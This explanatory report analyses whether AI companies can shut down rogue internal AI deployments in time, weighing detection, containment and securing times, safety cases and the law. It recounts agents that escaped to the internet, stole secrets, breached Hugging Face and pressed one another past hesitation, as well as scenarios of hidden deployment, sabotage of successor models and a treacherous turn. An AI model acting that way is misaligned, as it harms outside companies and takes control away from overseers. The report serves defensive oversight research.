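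On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found at OpenAI in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified this. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that OpenAI didn't specify which improvements would justify restoring internet access.

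Anthropic's earlier pauses followed incidents in July, but no incident prompted its November delay in training its latest model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the delay on 30 November to hold the company to a higher standard of safety. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, moved from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research continues and that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January.

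Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The wait is meant to slow AI systems' contribution to building their successors. It would also give staff time to study a new model before the model starts some of the work that would bring it close to weights and training systems.

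These cases suggest that the cost of a three-day shutdown wouldn't necessarily deter a large AI company. Stopping 100,000 GPUs for 11 days would cost $66 million at the earlier price, although OpenAI's pause didn't leave all its machines idle. But the companies paused when they already knew about an incident or had time to plan, so these cases are weak evidence that an engineer who saw a 5% chance of a rogue deployment would feel free to stop a cluster at night. OpenAI later said that its September pause had hurt its competitive position, and it wants common industry standards so that companies that spend more time on safety don't fall behind.

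### Making the case before training continues

A company can also decide in advance what evidence it will require before training continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system. OpenAI's proposal applies them earlier because a model can attack the company's systems while it is still in training.

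OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

In October, OpenAI said that large-scale attacks by its own agents were now part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). These attacks test containment, and the agents' attempts to hide test the monitors. By November, every research job in which agents query a model needed an approved safety case.

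OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's conclusions, with oversight from the board committee. A firmer rule would require someone outside the research team to approve the case whenever a model gets access to weights, administrator accounts or the code of its monitors.

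A safety case could also help the engineer who has to decide whether to shut the cluster down. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could invalidate that reasoning. If the reasoning assumes that agents can't communicate across sandboxes, evidence that they share a message board should be enough to stop the run, without proof that they were planning anything. The case could also state how long a shutdown took in the latest drill, measured from the alarm, not from the decision to shut down.

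### Laws that reach internal use

All of these are the companies' own rules. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, examines how far the law covers AI systems that a company uses only internally. The table summarises their comparison of the laws as of January 2026.

| Law | Does it reach internal use? | Reporting duties | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Apparently, if a company puts a system into service for its "own use"; systems made and used solely for scientific research are exempt | Serious incidents throughout a model's life; detailed model reports only when it goes on the market | The company judges which changes are big enough to require a new assessment |
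| California's SB 53 | Yes, explicitly | Quarterly risk summaries on internal use; incidents within 15 days | Key terms undefined; no independent verification |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, explicitly | Quarterly risk summaries on internal use; incidents within 72 hours | Key terms undefined; no independent verification; no protection for whistleblowers |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Not enforceable until external release | Regulators could request code, data and weights | Regulators would need to know which company to investigate |

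New York finalised RAISE after the comparison appeared, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper don't cover Illinois's SB 315.

The EU's research exemption could matter for a case like OpenAI's in July, because a prototype that a company never intends to release might be used solely for scientific research, unlike a model that writes the company's production code. *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote partly to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, covers models deployed externally, but covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that come from circumventing oversight.

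The reporting deadlines are short enough for a regulator to learn from an incident but too long for it to help end one. At the rough rate used earlier, one agent could take about 26,000 actions in 72 hours. Quarterly summaries also go out of date quickly, because a company can retrain an internal model or give it new permissions without the public release that would normally prompt a new assessment. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators need information to oversee internal systems but often can't get it unless they already have that oversight.

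None of the duties in their comparison requires a company to test whether it can shut down a cluster. The AI Act requires that human overseers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, be able to interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure, but an AI company's research agents wouldn't normally count as high-risk. California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed the bill.

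SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that promised regular shutdown drills in its framework would be legally required to hold them.

Amodei wants federal law to go further and require risk assessments before each new training run and before a company uses a model internally, according to UA.News's report on his November essay. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and independent assessors would work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Kwon and Casper point out that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. An assessor with similar access could attend an unannounced shutdown drill and time it.

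## When would retaking the cluster come too late?

A drill that times a shutdown gives a company one of the three numbers it needs to judge whether it could retake a cluster before an AI did lasting harm. The company is in time if:

detection time + containment time < securing time

Detection time runs from the AI's first unauthorised action to the alert that leads staff to stop it. Containment time runs from that alert until the AI can no longer act, so it includes investigating the alert and deciding how to respond. Securing time runs from the first unauthorised action until the AI has done something that a shutdown can't undo, such as copying its weights to someone else's machines.

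Detection time continues if staff dismiss an alert. OpenAI's agents carried on for 22 days after the alert of 27 June, and ending detection time at that alert would have left those days out.

Staff can measure the first two times in drills, but they can only guess the third because they don't know the AI's goal. The securing time also differs for each irreversible outcome, so a company might act soon enough to keep its weights but too late to protect another company.

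### The dates of July 2026

The attack on outside companies can be timed from 00:06 on 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet. Responders began stopping the runs about 282 hours later, and detection took all but five and a half of those hours. The times in the table come from OpenAI's technical report.

| What the agents secured outside OpenAI | Time | Hours after the start |
|---|---|---|
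| Control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform | 9 July, 08:30 | 32 |
| Storage in someone else's account at a company OpenAI doesn't name | 9 July, 18:59 | 43 |
| 14 working Hugging Face user credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | 58 |
| The ability to run commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | 88 |
| Hugging Face's private source code | 13 July, 00:50 | 121 |

OpenAI was too late for all of these, and missed even the last by more than six days. Containment took only about 2% of the 282 hours, so a switch that stopped the agents within seconds of the alert would have made almost no difference to Hugging Face.

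Containment time mattered much more for OpenAI's own cluster. The agents stole the 956 secrets 2 hours 40 minutes after the alert. If staff had stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, they would probably have prevented that theft and the takeover of the cluster that followed.

OpenAI's newer rules allow about an hour between a monitor detecting a serious problem and staff pausing the run. That is shorter than every time in the table, so the pause would come soon enough, provided the monitor detects the first internet access. But OpenAI claims only that its current monitor would have paged staff "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents first got data out of a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July. A page exactly one day earlier would have come about 20 hours after they took control of the application on Modal.

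Agents can also move faster than they did in July. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research job got their own program running on Hugging Face's public hosting service 63 minutes after their first logged requests to Hugging Face. The program relayed their web traffic. A company that used its full hour would have had three minutes to spare against those agents.

Monitors therefore need to raise alerts early as well as accurately, but most tests measure only accuracy. For *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) built 9,429 records of coding agents at work, including some in which the agent turns harmful at a marked step. They counted how often a monitor's first alert came at that step or within the next three. At the rough rate of 360 actions an hour used earlier, three steps take 30 seconds.

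One monitor with 847 hand-written rules flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but only 23% of those alerts came in the right window, no better than random timing. That is about 20 timely alerts for every 100 harmful runs. Most of the other alerts came too early, while the agent was still writing harmless code. A company that stopped the run at every alert would prevent the harm, but it would also stop a lot of legitimate work, and staff who kept finding nothing wrong would soon ignore the alerts. A monitor that assessed the code's purpose, instead of matching patterns in it, raised 89% of its alerts in the window.

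These results come from artificial runs that were written by older models and average about 13 steps. An agent that works for days and tries to look normal would be harder to time.

### Did a copy of the model get out?

Access to outside systems and a lasting copy of the model are different kinds of harm. Access to outside systems certainly happened in July. There is no public evidence that a lasting copy was made, but OpenAI's report doesn't expressly rule it out.

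The agents had enough time to copy out a model. Copying out a one-terabyte model in 282 hours would have taken a steady 7.9 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a high-definition video stream. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size or the total amount of data that left. The largest file for which it gives a size is 731 megabytes, and the agents were bringing that file in.

The essay *…but have the weights left the server?* argues that the public should demand proof that no copy escaped, after this incident and whenever an AI gets out of its sandbox. It concedes that an escaped copy "doesn't seem all that likely" here. That seems right, because the agents were trying to get a passing score, and a second copy running elsewhere wouldn't have helped them get one.

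OpenAI could mostly settle the question with the access records of the storage that holds the weights, the volume of data that left the research network, and a list of what the 956 secrets opened. The records would have to come from systems the agents never controlled. OpenAI had encrypted the research model by 28 July (OpenAI, 2026), which protects the copies it still has but would not affect a usable copy that had already left.

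### What a shutdown can't undo

| Outcome | What remains after the shutdown | Safeguard that bears on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something has copied the weights out | A model that anyone with enough hardware can run | Limits on the volume of outgoing data |
| The AI holds outside machines or accounts | Its programs and stolen passwords at other companies | Limits on destinations; fast warnings to those companies |
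| The AI has altered a successor model or security code | A flaw in something the company trusts | Independent review; older checkpoints and code |
| The AI has persuaded or misled staff | People who delay the shutdown or reverse it | Rules agreed in advance; a decision-maker who doesn't work with the model |
| The AI controls several sites | A site from which it can retake the others | Separate administrators; a stop that reaches all sites at once |

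Unlike most measures, limits on outgoing data let the company choose the securing time. The limit of 10 megabits per second in the earlier example gives staff 9.3 days, which wouldn't have been enough in July, when OpenAI needed 11.7 days. It is unclear how many companies have limits this strict. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants in its discussions were significantly concerned that security at leading AI companies lags behind the strategic value of the weights.

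If the AI already controls machines outside the company, their owners have to remove it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It did so without OpenAI's help and without knowing whose agent it was. A smaller company might not have noticed the attack until someone told it. A developer that suspects its agents have broken into another company's systems should therefore warn that company immediately, before finishing its own investigation.

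The company has weeks of training and testing in which to find sabotage of a successor model, even though the sabotage itself might take only a few actions, as Redwood Research warns. If a model corrupts its successor's training data, the company can still discard the successor and train again. The loss becomes hard to reverse once the company lets the successor approve code, monitor other agents or train the next model. A mandatory wait before a new model gets such work would give the company more time. Altered security code gives staff less time, because it takes effect as soon as the company installs it.

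Persuasion mainly lengthens containment time. In July the agents persuaded one another. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

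An engineer who has worked with a model for months may find its explanation of a strange alert convincing and put off a shutdown, though neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators describe this happening. OpenAI's 30-minute rule helps because staff need proof to keep a run going, not to stop it. The suspect model's own account shouldn't count as that proof.

With several sites, containment is complete only when the last one stops. If one team needs two hours per site, five sites take ten hours, and an AI still running at the fifth might have retaken the first. Five teams working at the same time would need two hours. The same applies to copies of a model. If containment means stopping every copy of the suspect family, OpenAI took ten days in July rather than five and a half hours.

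### Could staff manage without the suspect model?

A company might also be able to shut a model down but unable to work without it. Staff would need to keep essential systems running, investigate the intrusion and rebuild the cluster, and these jobs depend on AI to different degrees.

OpenAI kept operating through its 11-day pause in September, which is some reassuring evidence that a company can keep its systems running. But OpenAI still had its older models, and it wasn't rebuilding a captured cluster at the time.

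Investigating without AI looks much harder. If each transcript took four hours to read, the three investigators would have needed about 217 working days to read the 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues had. An unrelated model, like the one Hugging Face used, might be weaker, but staff wouldn't have to rely on the suspected model.

Rebuilding may be the worst of the three. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, and people usually know less about code they didn't write. Suppose agents do 80% of the work in a rebuild that takes five days. If staff did all of it themselves at their old pace, it would take 25 days. At $6 million a day for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the extra 20 days would cost $120 million.

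Executives facing that rebuild would be tempted to bring the suspect model back to help with the repairs. If they did, the off switch would still work, but the company would be running the model again before anyone had established that it was safe. OpenAI's two August accounts don't mention rehearsing a rebuild without its own models. A company could run a small test by having staff rebuild one segment with an unrelated model, then with no model, and timing both.

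Faster containment may increase dependence on AI. OpenAI's stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and it relies on AI monitors to read its agents' reasoning. If the monitor is a copy of the suspected model or closely related to it, staff can't trust its reports when they need them. Staff need at least one way to detect and stop a run without relying on either model.

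### Would a capable system wait until shutdown no longer mattered?

Shlegeris thinks a company can reliably end a rogue internal deployment because it knows where the data centre is. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a different possibility, a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, because people could still stop it, and acts against them only once it is strong enough that they can't.

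Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July incident, wrote an essay in a personal capacity about how this might happen inside an AI company. In her scenario, agents set up a lasting hidden deployment, bring newer and more capable models into the group, and weaken the company's security and monitoring. Meanwhile the company hands them more of its work, until they control how it develops its next models. By then, governments and armies may also depend on the company's models.

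Shlegeris and Bostrom could both be right, because Shlegeris's claim is about how long containment takes and Bostrom's is about how long detection takes. Containment stays quick if the company is willing to cut the power. But an AI that can choose when people notice it can stay hidden until it has secured something permanent. Cutting the power would then still shut down the cluster, but it would achieve little.

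Shlegeris and Bostrom differ over how capable the AI is, and so over whether it can prepare without doing anything suspicious. Shlegeris is considering models that aren't wildly more intelligent than people and have to take many risky actions. Bostrom's AI may do nothing that anyone recognises as risky until the end. Shlegeris's argument also depends on everything important staying in the data centre. In Cotra's scenario, the company may also no longer want to turn its agents off, because it depends on them for nearly everything.

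The July agents crashed a shared service and filled a message board with tens of thousands of messages long before it would have been too late to shut them down. Cotra thinks they barely tried to hide, and could have hidden much better if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automatic scorer. In August 2026 she expected frontier agents to be capable of a lasting hidden deployment within about six months, though METR had found in tests earlier that year that stealth was one of the agents' weaker skills. Still, a company would be unwise to assume that the next rogue agents will be as easy to notice.

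Rebuilding machines on a schedule, whether or not anything looks wrong, can limit how much an AI gains by waiting. If a company with 100,000 GPUs in 50 segments wipes and reinstalls each segment once a week, and each is out of use for eight hours, it loses about 5% of its capacity, or $2 million a week at $2.50 per GPU-hour. An AI hidden in one segment would then have at most a week there, even if it did nothing suspicious. This wouldn't help if the AI controlled the system that does the reinstalling or had already moved elsewhere, and it wouldn't remove sabotage from approved work.

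### What recovery costs after an escape

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a preliminary analysis for RAND, starts where all of this has failed. A rogue AI has spread across the world's computers and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He examines three extreme responses that someone could in principle carry out quickly and without international agreement:

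- setting off a nuclear weapon at high altitude, so that its electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics over a huge area
- shutting down the internet worldwide
- releasing a specialised AI to hunt down the rogue one

None of the three is sure to work, and all could do enormous damage to everyone else. The world economy produces about $300 billion a day, so an internet shutdown that cut output by a tenth would cost $30 billion a day, roughly 5,000 times as much as stopping a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

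Governments would also have to work out whose AI it was. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US officials advising the president after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need because it would shape the international response. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI needed each other's records to establish whose agents had attacked. If a model escapes and its developer hurriedly wipes the cluster, similar records may be lost. A company that is too late to prevent the escape should still retake the cluster and preserve the evidence, because its logs may be the best available record of what escaped and where it went first.
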